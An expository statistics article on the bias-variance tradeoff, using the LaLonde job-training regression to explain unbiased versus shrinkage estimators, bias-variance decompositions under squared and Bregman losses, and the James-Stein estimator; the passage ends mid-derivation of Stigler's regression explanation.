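# The bias-variance tradeoff: why machine learning accepts biased, non-normal estimators

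## What do classical statistics and machine learning each ask of an estimator?

The bias-variance tradeoff is the tension between two sources of error in anything learned from a limited sample. Bias is the error that would remain after averaging the answers from many samples, and variance is how much the answer changes from one sample to the next. An analyst can often reduce variance by accepting some bias, for example by pulling every answer part of the way toward an overall average, and most machine learning methods do this on purpose. Classical statistics developed around estimators with little or no bias, and the standard errors and confidence intervals in most empirical papers rely on the absence of bias.

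In 2001, the Berkeley statistician Leo Breiman described the difference as one between two cultures. Researchers in one culture assume that a particular random model generated the data, and they estimate its parameters. Those in the other treat the mechanism as unknown and look for an algorithm that works. Breiman thought his fellow statisticians relied far too heavily on models. *Machine Learning Methods Economists Should Know About* (Athey and Imbens, 2019) argues that this criticism no longer applies to statistics but still applies to economics.

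### One regression, two questions

A job-training experiment gives a convenient example. Peng Ding's textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) reanalyses data that the economist Robert LaLonde published on in 1986. The experimenters assigned people at random either to a training programme or to a comparison group. For each of 445 people the data hold an outcome, earnings in 1978, and eleven features: whether the person was in the programme, plus ten facts from before it began (age, years of schooling, ethnicity, marital status, earlier earnings and so on). A linear regression writes earnings as

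$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_{11} x_{11} + \varepsilon,$$

where the $x$'s are the features, the $\beta$'s are unknown coefficients and $\varepsilon$ is the error, which stands for everything about a person's earnings that the features leave out. Ordinary least squares picks the coefficients that make the sum of squared gaps between actual and fitted earnings as small as possible. For the programme it gives a coefficient of 1,671: comparing people alike on the other ten features, those in the programme earned about 1,671 dollars more.

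A policymaker might ask how much a programme raises earnings, while a caseworker might ask how much the next applicant will earn. Both can use the same fitted line, but a line that estimates the programme's effect well can predict an applicant's earnings poorly, and vice versa. Most of the disagreement between classical statistics and machine learning comes from this difference in goals.

### Estimands, estimators and their errors

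The *estimand* is the unknown quantity an analyst wants to learn, here the true programme coefficient. An *estimator*, such as least squares, is a rule that turns data into a number. The number least squares gives for a particular dataset, here 1,671, is an *estimate*.

Nobody knows the true value, so statisticians can't say how far 1,671 is from it. Instead, they study the rule that produced the estimate. If they repeated the experiment many times, each time drawing 445 new people from the same population and applying least squares, the estimates would vary. The pattern of that variation is the estimator's *sampling distribution*. The average of the estimates minus the true value is the estimator's *bias*. The average squared distance of the estimates from their own average is its *variance*.

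The regression itself provides a small example of bias. The mean squared gap between actual and fitted earnings over all $n$ people underestimates the error variance on average, because the least-squares coefficients are the ones that minimise those squared gaps. Ding shows that its expected value is the true error variance times $(n-p)/n$, where $p$ is the number of coefficients. With 445 people and twelve coefficients (eleven features and the constant), the shortfall is 2.7 per cent. Dividing the sum of squared gaps by $n-p$ instead of $n$ removes the bias, and statistical software does this by default.

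To compare estimators, an analyst also needs a *loss* function, which measures how bad each error is. The usual choice is squared error, under which a miss of 200 dollars is four times as bad as a miss of 100. The *risk* of an estimator is its expected loss over repeated samples. Risk depends on the unknown truth, so an estimator may have low risk if the programme's effect is close to zero and high risk if the effect is large. Under squared-error loss, the risk is the mean squared error, which equals squared bias plus variance.

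### Unbiased, and best linear unbiased

An estimator is *unbiased* if its bias is zero for every possible true value. A rule that ignores the data and always returns 1,500 dollars has zero bias if the true effect is 1,500 dollars, but it is not an unbiased estimator because its bias is nonzero for any other true effect.

Least squares is unbiased if the linear equation is right and the errors average zero at every combination of features. If the errors also have the same variance and are uncorrelated with one another, then by the Gauss-Markov theorem least squares is the *best linear unbiased estimator*. "Linear" means the estimate is a weighted sum of the outcomes, where the weights can be any function of the features but cannot depend on the outcomes. "Best" means smallest variance, for each coefficient and for every weighted combination of coefficients.

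Researchers have argued over whether the Gauss-Markov theorem needs the word "linear". The econometrician Bruce Hansen proposed a "modern" version without it. Pötscher and Preinerstorfer replied in *A Modern Gauss-Markov Theorem?* (2022) that Hansen's version requires rival estimators to be unbiased under a much wider set of error distributions, and that only linear estimators can meet this requirement, so linearity returns "through a backdoor". *What Estimators Are Unbiased For Linear Models?* (2022) takes a middle position, requiring rivals to be unbiased only when the errors are independent. Under this weaker requirement, least squares still has the smallest variance among these estimators, provided that the errors also have equal variances.

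The outcome of that dispute changes little for the bias-variance tradeoff. Every version of the theorem compares least squares only with other *unbiased* estimators, which leaves out biased estimators with much smaller variance. Ding calls unbiasedness a natural requirement for many problems, but adds that some biased estimators do better when there are many features.

### Asymptotic normality and the 1.96 interval

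Knowing that an estimator is right on average doesn't tell the policymaker how far off 1,671 might be. For that an analyst needs the shape and the width of the sampling distribution, and the usual route to both is *asymptotic normality*. An estimator $\hat\beta$ of $\beta$ is asymptotically normal if, as the sample size $n$ grows,

$$\sqrt{n}\,(\hat\beta - \beta) \;\to\; N(0, V),$$

that is, if the estimation error, multiplied by the square root of the sample size, approaches a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and some fixed variance $V$. Written the other way round, in a large sample the estimate is approximately normal, centred on the truth, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{V/n}$. Four times the data halves the typical error.

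An estimate of that standard deviation is the *standard error*. For least squares, under the equal-variance assumption, the standard error of coefficient $j$ is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{se}}_j = \sqrt{\hat\sigma^2\,[(X^{\mathsf T}X)^{-1}]_{jj}},$$

where $\hat\sigma^2$ is the estimated error variance and $X$ is the table of features, one row per person. For the programme coefficient it comes to 641 dollars.

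A normal variable falls within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95 per cent of the time. So if the estimate is roughly normal and centred on the truth, the interval

$$\hat\beta \pm 1.96\,\widehat{\mathrm{se}}$$

contains the truth in about 95 per cent of samples. Here that means 1,671 plus or minus 1,257, or roughly 414 to 2,928 dollars. The 95 per cent describes the procedure over many repetitions of the experiment. This one interval either contains the true effect or it doesn't.

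The word "asymptotic" earns its place in this example. If the errors were themselves exactly normal, theory would supply an exact interval at any sample size, and with 445 people it would be almost identical to the one above. They are nothing of the kind. The largest gap between actual and fitted earnings is 53,119 dollars above the line, the largest below it is 9,612, and more than half of the people sit below. A few people earned a lot. The interval is still reasonable because a coefficient is a weighted sum over hundreds of people, and such sums tend toward the normal shape even when the individual errors are badly skewed. (Errors whose variance differs from person to person call for another standard error formula, but the reasoning is the same.)

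A 95 per cent interval needs the estimator to be both approximately normal and centred on the truth. The figure 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, and if the bias is a good fraction of a standard error, the interval will miss the truth more than 5 per cent of the time. A little bias does no harm if it shrinks faster than the standard error. The shortfall in the naive error variance, for example, is proportional to $1/n$, while standard errors shrink only like $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the bias becomes negligible in large samples. Bias is dangerous when it stays comparable to the standard error as the sample grows.

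### Predicting a new case

Now take the caseworker's question. The predictor is the fitted line evaluated at the new applicant's features, and the loss is the squared gap between predicted and actual earnings. If the regression model is right, and the applicant has features $x$, the gap has variance

$$\sigma^2 + \sigma^2\,x^{\mathsf T}(X^{\mathsf T}X)^{-1}x.$$

Only the second term, which comes from not knowing the coefficients exactly, shrinks as the sample grows. The first is the variance of the applicant's own error, and it is large in the training data, where the estimated standard deviation of the errors is 6,517 dollars and the eleven features together account for under 6 per cent of the variation in earnings. Someone who knew every coefficient exactly would still typically be wrong by thousands of dollars. A textbook 95 per cent interval for one new person's earnings would extend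 at least 12,770 dollars in each direction, about ten times as far as the interval for the programme effect, and it isn't trustworthy because it assumes normal errors. So a regression can be informative about a coefficient even when it is nearly useless for predicting individuals.

Machine-learning researchers split their data into *training data*, which they use to fit a predictor, and *test data*, which they use only to score it. With the job-training data, they might fit a model to 400 people, predict the outcomes of the other 45, and average the squared errors. This average, the *test error*, estimates the predictor's risk. Scoring the model on its training data would make it look more accurate than it is. For example, a regression with as many coefficients as people fits its own data perfectly but may predict badly for new people, a problem called overfitting.

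This check needs very few assumptions. The main one, according to Athey's *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics* (2019), is that training and test cases are independent draws from the same distribution. But the check also needs test data that contain the answers, and no dataset contains the true programme effect, because nobody can observe what a person who took part would have earned otherwise, or the reverse. Athey says this is why a test set cannot directly measure how uncertain a parameter estimate is, and why econometricians prove theorems about asymptotic normality instead.

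People who want a causal coefficient will often give up predictive accuracy to get it. Athey's example is the effect of price on a firm's sales. Firms raise prices when demand is strong, so a plain regression on price may predict sales very well and still give a misleading estimate of how a price rise affects them. Economists therefore often use instrumental variables, a method that relies only on the part of the price variation that comes from something unrelated to demand, such as the cost of the firm's inputs. The resulting model may predict sales very badly. Athey says economists accept this because they want an unbiased estimate, although instrumental-variables estimates are only close to unbiased, and only in large samples.

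In the job-training regression, the coefficient on being married is −146 dollars, with a standard error of 882. Athey and Imbens point out that if a feature's true coefficient is zero, or close to it, leaving the feature out gives better predictions. A caseworker predicting earnings could sensibly drop marital status and lose nothing. But dropping a feature amounts to estimating its coefficient as exactly zero whatever the data, which is a biased estimator with no variance. A sociologist who wanted to know how marriage relates to earnings could hardly report that zero as an estimate.

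Daoud and Dubhashi (2020), in *Statistical modeling*, describe a third, hybrid culture in which researchers use machine learning inside causal studies. They argue that the distinction between predicted outcomes and estimated coefficients, taken to its limit, "melts away". This seems fair as a description of how researchers work, but less convincing as a claim about what makes an estimator good. *Comment on "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures"* (2021) warns that in these hybrid studies, tuning the intermediate pieces for predictive accuracy alone can make the final causal estimate worse.

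### The claim of Athey and Imbens

Supervised machine learning, which learns to predict an outcome from examples, aims for low squared error on new data. Athey and Imbens (2016) argue in an earlier survey, *The State of Applied Econometrics*, that this aim leads to trading bias against variance. Successful methods accept some bias, for instance by shrinking a model's parameters toward an average, because the variance falls by more than the squared bias rises. Their predictions are therefore typically biased, and the estimators may be neither asymptotically normal nor centred on the estimand, in which case the 1.96 interval is no longer justified. Machine-learning researchers accordingly put little weight on asymptotic normality, and when they do prove theorems about a method, these are often worst-case bounds, which guarantee that the expected error stays below some level for every truth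 in a stated class.

Athey and Imbens assert this in passing, without proof, and with varying confidence. They write that aiming at test error "implies" a tradeoff, but only that estimators "may not" be normal and centred, and that theory "often" takes the form of bounds. Their caution is warranted because the effect of accepting bias depends on the data. With a handful of features and a very large sample, least squares has so little variance that accepting bias gains hardly anything. A method tuned purely for prediction may then end up almost indistinguishable from least squares, with an interval that is still roughly right. With hundreds of features and a few hundred people, the gain from bias can be large, and the usual interval can be badly wrong.

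## Why does minimising error on new data call for bias?

Minimising prediction error can require a biased estimator, and a little algebra shows why. Suppose an outcome equals an unknown function of the features plus an error, $Y = f(x) + \varepsilon$, where the error has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. A learning method turns a training sample into a fitted function $\hat f$, and the analyst uses $\hat f(x)$ to predict the outcome of a new case with features $x$. The analyst wants to minimise the squared difference between $Y$ and $\hat f(x)$, averaged over all the training samples that might have been drawn and all the errors the new case might have.

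### The decomposition

Write $\bar f(x)$ for the average of $\hat f(x)$ over training samples. Adding and subtracting $f(x)$ and $\bar f(x)$ splits the miss into pieces:

$$Y - \hat f(x) = \underbrace{Y - f(x)}_{\text{the new case's error}} + \underbrace{f(x) - \bar f(x)}_{\text{minus the bias}} + \underbrace{\bar f(x) - \hat f(x)}_{\text{sampling wobble}}.$$

Squaring the right-hand side gives three squares and three cross terms, and every cross term averages to zero. The bias is a fixed number, so when it multiplies the new case's error or the wobble, the product averages to zero because each of those does. That leaves the product of the new case's error and the wobble. The new case played no part in the training, so the two are independent, and the average of their product is the product of their averages, which is again zero. What remains is

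$$E\big[(Y - \hat f(x))^2\big] = \sigma^2 + \big(\bar f(x) - f(x)\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\big(\hat f(x)\big),$$

or irreducible noise plus squared bias plus variance.

The independence step fails if the analyst scores the method on its own training data. Each person's error pulls the fitted line toward that person's outcome, so the last cross term is negative. For a correct linear model with $p$ coefficients and $n$ people, the variance of the fitted values averages $\sigma^2 p/n$ and the cross term averages $-2\sigma^2 p/n$, so the expected training error is $\sigma^2(1 - p/n)$. The $p/n$ term is the 2.7 per cent shortfall in the job-training regression. For new people with the same features, the expected error is $\sigma^2(1 + p/n)$, which is 2.7 per cent above $\sigma^2$.

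No method can remove $\sigma^2$. The other two terms, squared bias and variance, add up, so a caseworker who cares about squared error has no reason to prefer a unit of one to a unit of the other. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, traces part of the difference between explanatory and predictive modelling to this sum, because people who want to explain concentrate on the bias, while people who want to predict minimise the total. An unbiased method has zero bias but may have high variance, so its total need not be the smallest.

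The formula also limits how much bias can reduce the error. If the linear model is right, no method can lower the expected error of least squares by more than the variance term. That term is about 2.6 per cent of the total with twelve coefficients and 445 people, and would be 31 per cent with 200 coefficients and the same number of people.

### Shrinking a single mean

The arithmetic is easiest to see with no features at all. An analyst wants an unknown mean $\theta$ and has a sample mean that is unbiased with variance $v$. Instead of reporting the sample mean, the analyst multiplies it by a fixed number $c$. The result has bias $-(1-c)\theta$ and variance $c^2 v$, so its mean squared error is

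$$c^2 v + (1-c)^2\theta^2.$$

Now shrink by a small fraction $s$, so that $c = 1 - s$. The variance falls by roughly $2sv$, while the squared bias rises from zero to only $s^2\theta^2$. Shrinking by 1 per cent removes almost 2 per cent of the variance and adds one ten-thousandth of $\theta^2$. The saving is proportional to $s$ and the cost to $s$ squared, so for any finite $\theta$ there is some amount of shrinkage that helps. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best multiplier,

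$$c^* = \frac{\theta^2}{\theta^2 + v},$$

at which the error is $\theta^2 v/(\theta^2+v)$, always less than $v$.

With $v = 1$, the numbers look like this:

| True mean $\theta$ | Error of the plain mean | Error after halving it | Best multiplier | Error at the best multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

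Halving the mean is the best possible choice if $\theta = 1$ but a bad mistake if $\theta = 3$. The best amount of bias therefore depends on the true value, which the analyst is trying to estimate. Halving helps only if the true value lies within $\sqrt 3$ (about 1.73) standard errors of zero. For the training programme, with its standard error of 641 dollars, halving the estimate would reduce the expected squared error only if the true effect were under about 1,110 dollars.

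The best multiplier is no use as it stands, because it contains $\theta$. Any fixed $c$ below 1 does worse than the plain mean once $\theta$ is large enough, and the damage has no upper limit. Plugging the estimate in for $\theta$ produces a multiplier that itself varies from sample to sample, and the error formula above no longer applies. (The situation changes when an analyst estimates several quantities at once: with more than two features, Athey and Imbens note, there are estimators with lower expected squared error than least squares whatever the truth, a result that goes back to the statistician Charles Stein.)

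The best multiplier also depends on sample size. The variance of a mean of $n$ observations is $\sigma^2/n$, so for any nonzero $\theta$ the best multiplier approaches 1 as $n$ grows. With $\theta = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, it is 0.5 for one observation and 0.99 for a hundred. If an analyst kept halving the mean, the squared bias would remain $\theta^2/4$ however large the sample became.

### Leaving out a weak feature

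Dropping a feature from a regression is the extreme case, in which $c = 0$ for that feature's coefficient. Suppose the correct model includes a feature $z$, say marital status, with coefficient $\beta$. For each case, let $r$ be the part of $z$ left over after regressing $z$ on the other features, and let $S$ be the sum of $r^2$ over the training sample. The least-squares estimate of $\beta$ then has variance $\sigma^2/S$.

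If the analyst drops $z$, the other coefficients adjust and pick up the part of $z$ they can predict. The prediction for a new case is off by $r\beta$ on average, which adds $r^2\beta^2$ of squared bias. In exchange, the analyst no longer pays for the uncertainty in the estimate of $\beta$, which saves $r^2\sigma^2/S$ of variance. The factor $r^2$ cancels, and dropping the feature improves predictions exactly when

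$$|\beta| < \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt S},$$

in other words when the true coefficient is smaller than the standard deviation of its own estimate, which is what the standard error approximates. Because $r^2$ cancels, the verdict is the same for every new case, except that cases with $r = 0$ are unaffected.

So a wrong model can predict better than the right one, even when the analyst knows which is right. Shmueli shows this with a two-feature regression and cites a general version by Wu, Harris and McAuley. When $q$ features are dropped together, the smaller model predicts better if the squared bias, summed over the training cases, is less than $q\sigma^2$. The situations that Shmueli lists as favouring the smaller model all make $\sigma/\sqrt S$ large. Noisy outcomes increase $\sigma$, while a small sample, a narrow range of $z$, or a strong correlation between $z$ and the other features reduces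 $S$.

For marital status the standard error was 882 dollars, so dropping it improves the caseworker's predictions if the true coefficient lies between about −882 and 882. The estimate of −146 is well inside that range, but the 95 per cent interval runs from −1,875 to 1,583, so the true coefficient could lie outside it. Athey and Imbens suggest using cross-validation, which scores each candidate model on data held out from fitting, to guide such decisions. The choice matters little for a single feature, since dropping one whose true coefficient is zero lowers the average squared error by only $\sigma^2/n$, here about 0.2 per cent of the noise variance.

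These reductions in error add up when there are hundreds of weak features, as there often are in economic forecasting. *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* (Babii, Ghysels and Striaukas, 2023) describes penalties on large coefficients as a way to reduce variance by accepting some bias. It quotes the statisticians Bradley Efron and Trevor Hastie, who regard unbiasedness as a luxury when there are hundreds or thousands of parameters to estimate.

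Shmueli nevertheless ends the regression example with Hagerty and Srinivasan's warning that the model that predicts better is not necessarily the truer one.

### Averaging over neighbours

Regression lets an analyst drop or keep a feature. A nearest-neighbour method has a dial with many settings. To predict the outcome at $x$, it finds the $k$ training cases whose features are closest to $x$ and averages their outcomes. If the training features are fixed and the errors are independent with equal variance, then

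$$E\big[(Y - \hat f(x))^2\big] = \sigma^2 + \Big(f(x) - \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k} f(x_{(i)})\Big)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k},$$

where $x_{(1)}, \dots, x_{(k)}$ are the neighbours. Averaging over more of them always reduces the variance, in proportion to $1/k$. But it also brings in cases that are less and less like the one at hand.

Suppose the true function is $f(x) = x^2$, there is one training case at every whole number, and the analyst wants a prediction at $x = 0$, where the right answer is 0. With a noise variance of 9:

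| Neighbours $k$ | Average prediction | Squared bias | Variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 3 | 3.44 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 1.80 | 5.80 |
| 7 | 4 | 16 | 1.29 | 17.29 |

A single neighbour gives an unbiased prediction here, because one training case sits exactly at 0, but its error is more than twice that of three neighbours. With seven neighbours, bias dominates the error. If the noise variance were 100 instead of 9, five neighbours would be the best of these choices, because averaging helps more when outcomes are noisier. If $f$ were a straight line, the analyst could average over any odd $k$ without adding bias at 0, because the differences in $f$ on either side would cancel out.

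### An identity, not a law

The decomposition is an identity that holds for any method under squared error, and it does not require bias to rise when variance falls, as it does throughout the table. Multiplying the sample mean by 1.5 makes both worse, raising the variance to $2.25v$ and introducing a bias of $0.5\theta$. In the neighbour example, if the true values were 0 at $x=0$, 1 at $\pm1$ and −1 at $\pm2$, going from three neighbours to five would reduce the variance and remove the bias.

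Textbooks often say that more complex models have lower bias and higher variance. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, whom Shmueli quotes, qualify this with "Typically", and many familiar methods follow the pattern over much of their range. Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, credits Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992) with bringing the decomposition into machine learning, and cites later work that questions whether the pattern holds for all models.

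Bias is measured from the average prediction over training samples, which the method may be unable to produce from any single sample. Heskes uses Brown and Ali's example of a decision stump, which splits the data once and predicts one value on each side. The split falls in different places for different samples, so the average of many stumps has many small steps, which no single stump can match. A stump's bias is therefore not the same as the error of the best possible stump, and an analyst who equates the two will misjudge how much a richer model would help.

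A test set estimates only the total error. To separate bias from variance, an analyst has to know $f$, as in a simulation, or make assumptions about it.

### Other ways of measuring error

Many machine-learning methods minimise something other than squared error. A classifier that outputs probabilities, or a language model that predicts the next word, usually trains on *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Pfau (2025), in *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences*, proves that a split into noise, bias and variance exists for a whole family of losses that covers this case. (The result was already known, and an earlier version of the proof had been on Pfau's website since 2013.) A *Bregman divergence* starts from a strictly convex function $F$ and measures the gap at $t$ between $F$ and its tangent at $y$:

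$$D_F(t, y) = F(t) - F(y) - F'(y)(t - y).$$

In a Bregman divergence, choosing $F(t) = t^2$ gives squared error, and choosing a suitable entropy function gives cross-entropy, up to a term that does not depend on the prediction. A loss is *strictly proper* if its expected value is smallest only when the forecaster reports the true distribution. According to *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026), the risk under any such loss is a Bregman divergence plus a generalised entropy, which acts as the noise term.

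In Pfau's theorem, the centre of the predictions is the value whose $F'$ equals the mean of the predictions' $F'$ over training samples, rather than their ordinary mean. For a yes-or-no outcome under cross-entropy, this means averaging the log-odds. If two equally likely training samples lead to predicted probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the odds are 9 to 1 and 1 to 1. Averaging the log-odds gives central odds of 3 to 1, so the central prediction is 0.75, while the ordinary mean is 0.70. If the true probability is 0.75, the method has zero bias under cross-entropy even though it is biased in the usual sense.

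In *UMVUE-Type Estimators under Bregman Losses*, Kamatsuka and Watanabe (2026) show how this changes the classical idea of an unbiased estimator. If the loss is $D_F(\theta, \hat\theta)$, with the truth first, zero bias means that $F'(\hat\theta)$ equals $F'(\theta)$ on average. If the order is reversed, zero bias has its ordinary meaning. *A Bregman Perspective on Classification and Regression Trees* (2026) puts the estimate first, so its version of the identity uses the ordinary mean.

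A loss has a clean split if the noise doesn't depend on the predictions, the variance doesn't depend on the outcomes, and the bias compares only the centre of the predictions with the centre of the outcomes. Heskes proves that, conversely, any continuous, nonnegative loss that is zero only for a perfect prediction and has a clean split must be a Bregman divergence, possibly after an invertible change of variables. Squared error is the only symmetric one, again up to such a change.

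That excludes absolute error and, Heskes adds, the zero-one loss, which counts wrong classifications. Suppose the right answer for some case is "yes", and 40 per cent of training samples produce a classifier that outputs "yes". Making the classifier more erratic, so that half the samples produce a "yes", lowers its error rate from 60 to 50 per cent. If the right answer were "no", the same change would raise the error rate from 40 to 50 per cent. The effect of variability on this loss therefore depends on the right answer, so a variance term cannot be independent of that answer.

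Heskes regards the restriction to Bregman losses as a real limitation, because these losses are sensitive to outliers. In the job-training data, where one person earned 53,119 dollars more than the line predicted, an analyst might well prefer absolute error, but would then lose the clean split into bias and variance. Shrinkage can still reduce the expected absolute error. For example, if the true mean is zero, halving the sample mean halves its expected absolute error.

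## Can shrinkage help when the truth is unknown?

The best multiplier for a single sample mean depends on the unknown true mean, so shrinking one estimate by a fixed factor helps only if the true mean is close enough to zero. Stein (1956) proved in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal* that when an analyst estimates three or more means at once, a biased estimator can have a lower total error than the unbiased one whatever the true means are.

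### Domination and Stein's theorem

Suppose we want to estimate $k$ unknown means $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$ from independent normal observations $X_1, \dots, X_k$, where $X_i$ has mean $\theta_i$ and variance 1. (Each observation may be an average over many people, divided by its standard error.) The obvious estimate of $\theta_i$ is $X_i$, which is unbiased. If the loss is the sum of the $k$ squared errors, the risk of these estimates is $k$ whatever the true means are.

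One estimator *dominates* another if its risk is never higher, whatever the truth, and is lower for at least one truth. An estimator is *admissible* if no other estimator dominates it. Admissibility alone is a weak reason to use an estimator. The rule that always returns 1,500 dollars is admissible, because no other rule has zero error when the truth is exactly 1,500. Inadmissibility is a stronger reason to reject an estimator, because switching to one that dominates it lowers the expected loss for at least one truth and raises it for none.

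Stein proved that the unbiased estimator is admissible for one or two means but inadmissible for three or more. He thanked John Tukey and Herbert Robbins for helping to "break down my conviction that the usual procedure must be admissible".

He also gave a geometric reason for the result. Each observation has a noise variance of 1, so the sum of the $k$ squared observations is on average $k$ larger than the sum of the squared true means. If the squares of 100 true means sum to 100, the squares of the observations will sum to about 200, and with so many observations that total varies little relative to its size. An analyst who sees a total near 200 can therefore be almost certain that the observations, taken together, lie too far from zero. Multiplying them all by 0.71 would bring the sum of squares back to 100, but Stein showed that the multiplier with the lowest error is smaller, about 0.5.

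### The James–Stein formula and its proof

Stein's 1956 estimator contained two constants that he left unspecified. In 1961, James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave an explicit formula. The analyst picks any guess $\mu_i$ for each mean before seeing the data, computes $S = \sum (X_i - \mu_i)^2$, and estimates

$$\hat\theta_i = \mu_i + \Big(1 - \frac{k-2}{S}\Big)(X_i - \mu_i).$$

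The formula pulls the estimates strongly toward the guesses when the observations lie close to the guesses, but hardly moves the estimates when the observations lie far away, because $S$ is then large.

The proof is short. Measure everything from the guesses, so that every $\mu_i$ is zero. The error of the $i$th estimate is then $(X_i - \theta_i) - (k-2)X_i/S$. Squaring this, adding over $i$ and taking expectations gives

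$$\text{risk} = k \;-\; 2(k-2)\sum_{i} E\Big[(X_i-\theta_i)\frac{X_i}{S}\Big] \;+\; (k-2)^2 E\Big[\frac1S\Big].$$

The middle term still contains the unknown $\theta_i$. *Stein's lemma* removes it. For a normal variable with variance 1 and a smooth function $g$,

$$E[(X_i - \theta_i)\,g(X)] = E\Big[\frac{\partial g}{\partial X_i}\Big].$$

This takes one integration by parts, as Brandwein and Strawderman (2012) point out in *Stein Estimation for Spherically Symmetric Distributions*. The normal density $\varphi(x-\theta)$ has derivative $-(x-\theta)\varphi(x-\theta)$, so the left-hand side is minus the integral of $g$ times the derivative of the density. Integrating by parts moves the derivative onto $g$ and changes the sign, and the boundary terms vanish because the density falls to zero so fast.

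Now put $g = X_i/S$. Its derivative is $1/S - 2X_i^2/S^2$. Adding over all $k$ components gives $k/S - 2/S = (k-2)/S$, because the $X_i^2$ sum to $S$. The middle term therefore becomes $-2(k-2)^2E[1/S]$, and

$$\text{risk} = k - (k-2)^2\,E\Big[\frac1S\Big].$$

The subtracted quantity is positive whenever $k$ is at least 3, which proves that the shrinkage estimator dominates the unbiased one. The function $X_i/S$ is not smooth at $S=0$, but with three or more means the expectations stay finite and the step still holds. With two means the correction is zero and the formula returns the unbiased estimates. Replacing $k-2$ in the estimator by another constant $b$ changes the risk to $k - \big(2b(k-2) - b^2\big)E[1/S]$. Every $b$ between 0 and $2(k-2)$ gives a lower risk than the unbiased estimator, and $b = k-2$ gives the lowest.

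James and Stein's own proof was longer and did not use the lemma. *Estimation of the Mean of a Multivariate Normal Distribution* (Stein, 1981), the usual citation for the lemma, used it to derive an unbiased estimate of the risk of almost any estimator. For the James–Stein estimator, this risk estimate is $k - (k-2)^2/S$, which an analyst can compute from the data alone.

### How much does it gain?

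James and Stein worked out $E[1/S]$ exactly. Since the average of a reciprocal is at least the reciprocal of the average, their expression leads to a simple bound:

$$\text{risk} \le k - \frac{(k-2)^2}{k-2+\sum(\theta_i-\mu_i)^2}.$$

When every guess is right, the risk is exactly 2, however many means there are. As the guesses get worse the risk rises toward $k$ but never reaches it. Here are the numbers for ten means, along with those for the fixed rule of halving every observation's distance from its guess:

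| Distance of each true mean from its guess | Unbiased | Halving | James–Stein, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 6.44 |
| 2 | 10 | 12.5 | 8.67 |
| 3 | 10 | 25 | 9.35 |
| 10 | 10 | 252.5 | 9.94 |

The James–Stein formula gains less than halving at a distance of 1, but its risk is guaranteed to be lower than without shrinkage at every distance. It is also minimax, since no estimator has a worst-case risk below $k$. A bad guess eliminates nearly all of the gain but does no other harm.

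James and Stein extended the theorem to an unknown variance, provided there are separate data from which to estimate it, and to some non-normal errors. They also proved a version for losses that level off, because some people had worried that the result came from the way squared error grows without limit. But the theorem does depend on the loss combining the errors of all the components. Stein noted in 1956 that if the loss is the single largest error, little or no improvement may be possible.

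The James–Stein estimator is itself inadmissible. If $S$ is smaller than $k-2$, its multiplier is negative, and the formula moves each estimate past its guess and out the other side. Replacing negative multipliers by zero gives the "positive-part" version, which dominates the original. It has a kink where the multiplier reaches zero, and Maruyama and Takemura (2026), in *Improving the James–Stein estimator via q-number shrinkage*, offer a smooth alternative. With $u = (k-2)/S$, their multiplier is

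$$\frac{1}{1+u+u^2+\dots+u^m},$$

which is always positive. They prove that it dominates the original James–Stein formula if $m$ is at least $0.95\sqrt{k-2}$. For 18 means, $m = 4$ is enough. At $S = 16$ the positive-part rule would then discard the observations entirely, while the smooth rule keeps a fifth of each one's distance from its guess. Their theorem makes no comparison with the positive-part version.

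### Estimating the spread of the true means

The theorem is still strange after the algebraic proof, because the $k$ quantities can be unrelated, and it is hard to see why the data on one should change the estimate of another.

One explanation starts by supposing that the true means are themselves draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$. If the analyst knew $\mu$ and $\tau^2$, Bayes' rule would give the best estimate of each mean:

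$$\mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+1}(X_i-\mu).$$

This is the best multiplier for a single mean, $\theta^2/(\theta^2+v)$, with the typical squared distance $\tau^2$ in place of the unknown $\theta^2$. One observation provides almost no information about $\tau^2$, but we can estimate it from many observations because their variance around $\mu$ is $\tau^2+1$. The quantity $(k-2)/S$ is an unbiased estimate of $1/(\tau^2+1)$, and substituting it into Bayes' rule produces the James–Stein formula. Statisticians call this approach *empirical Bayes* because it estimates the prior distribution from the data.

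Estimating the spread adds little risk. With ten means and $\tau^2=1$, the unbiased estimator has a risk of 10 and Bayes' rule with the correct $\tau^2$ has an average risk of 5. According to the textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, the James–Stein estimator is only 20 per cent worse than Bayes' rule, so its average risk is 6.

So the other observations help because they show how far true values typically lie from the guess, and hence how much of any one observation's distance is probably noise. If the quantities really have nothing in common, no guess will suit them all, $S$ will be large, and the estimates will barely move. The theorem still holds in that case, but the gain may be too small to notice. (How much an analyst gains also depends on which quantities are grouped together and how they are coded.)

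### The wrong regression line

Empirical Bayes makes shrinkage plausible, but it assumes a distribution for the true means, and Stein's theorem doesn't. In 1990 the statistician Stigler gave an explanation that treats the true means as fixed numbers. He imagined plotting each true mean $\theta_i$ against its observation $X_i$. The average observation for a given true mean is that mean, so the line for predicting $X$ from $\theta$ has a slope of 1, and the unbiased estimates lie on it. But the analyst's problem is to predict $\theta$ from $X$. For that, the straight line with the smallest total squared error is the least-squares regression of $\theta$ on $X$, which has slope

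$$\beta = \frac{\sum(X_i-\bar X)(\theta_i-\bar\theta)}{\sum(X_i-\bar X)^2}.$$

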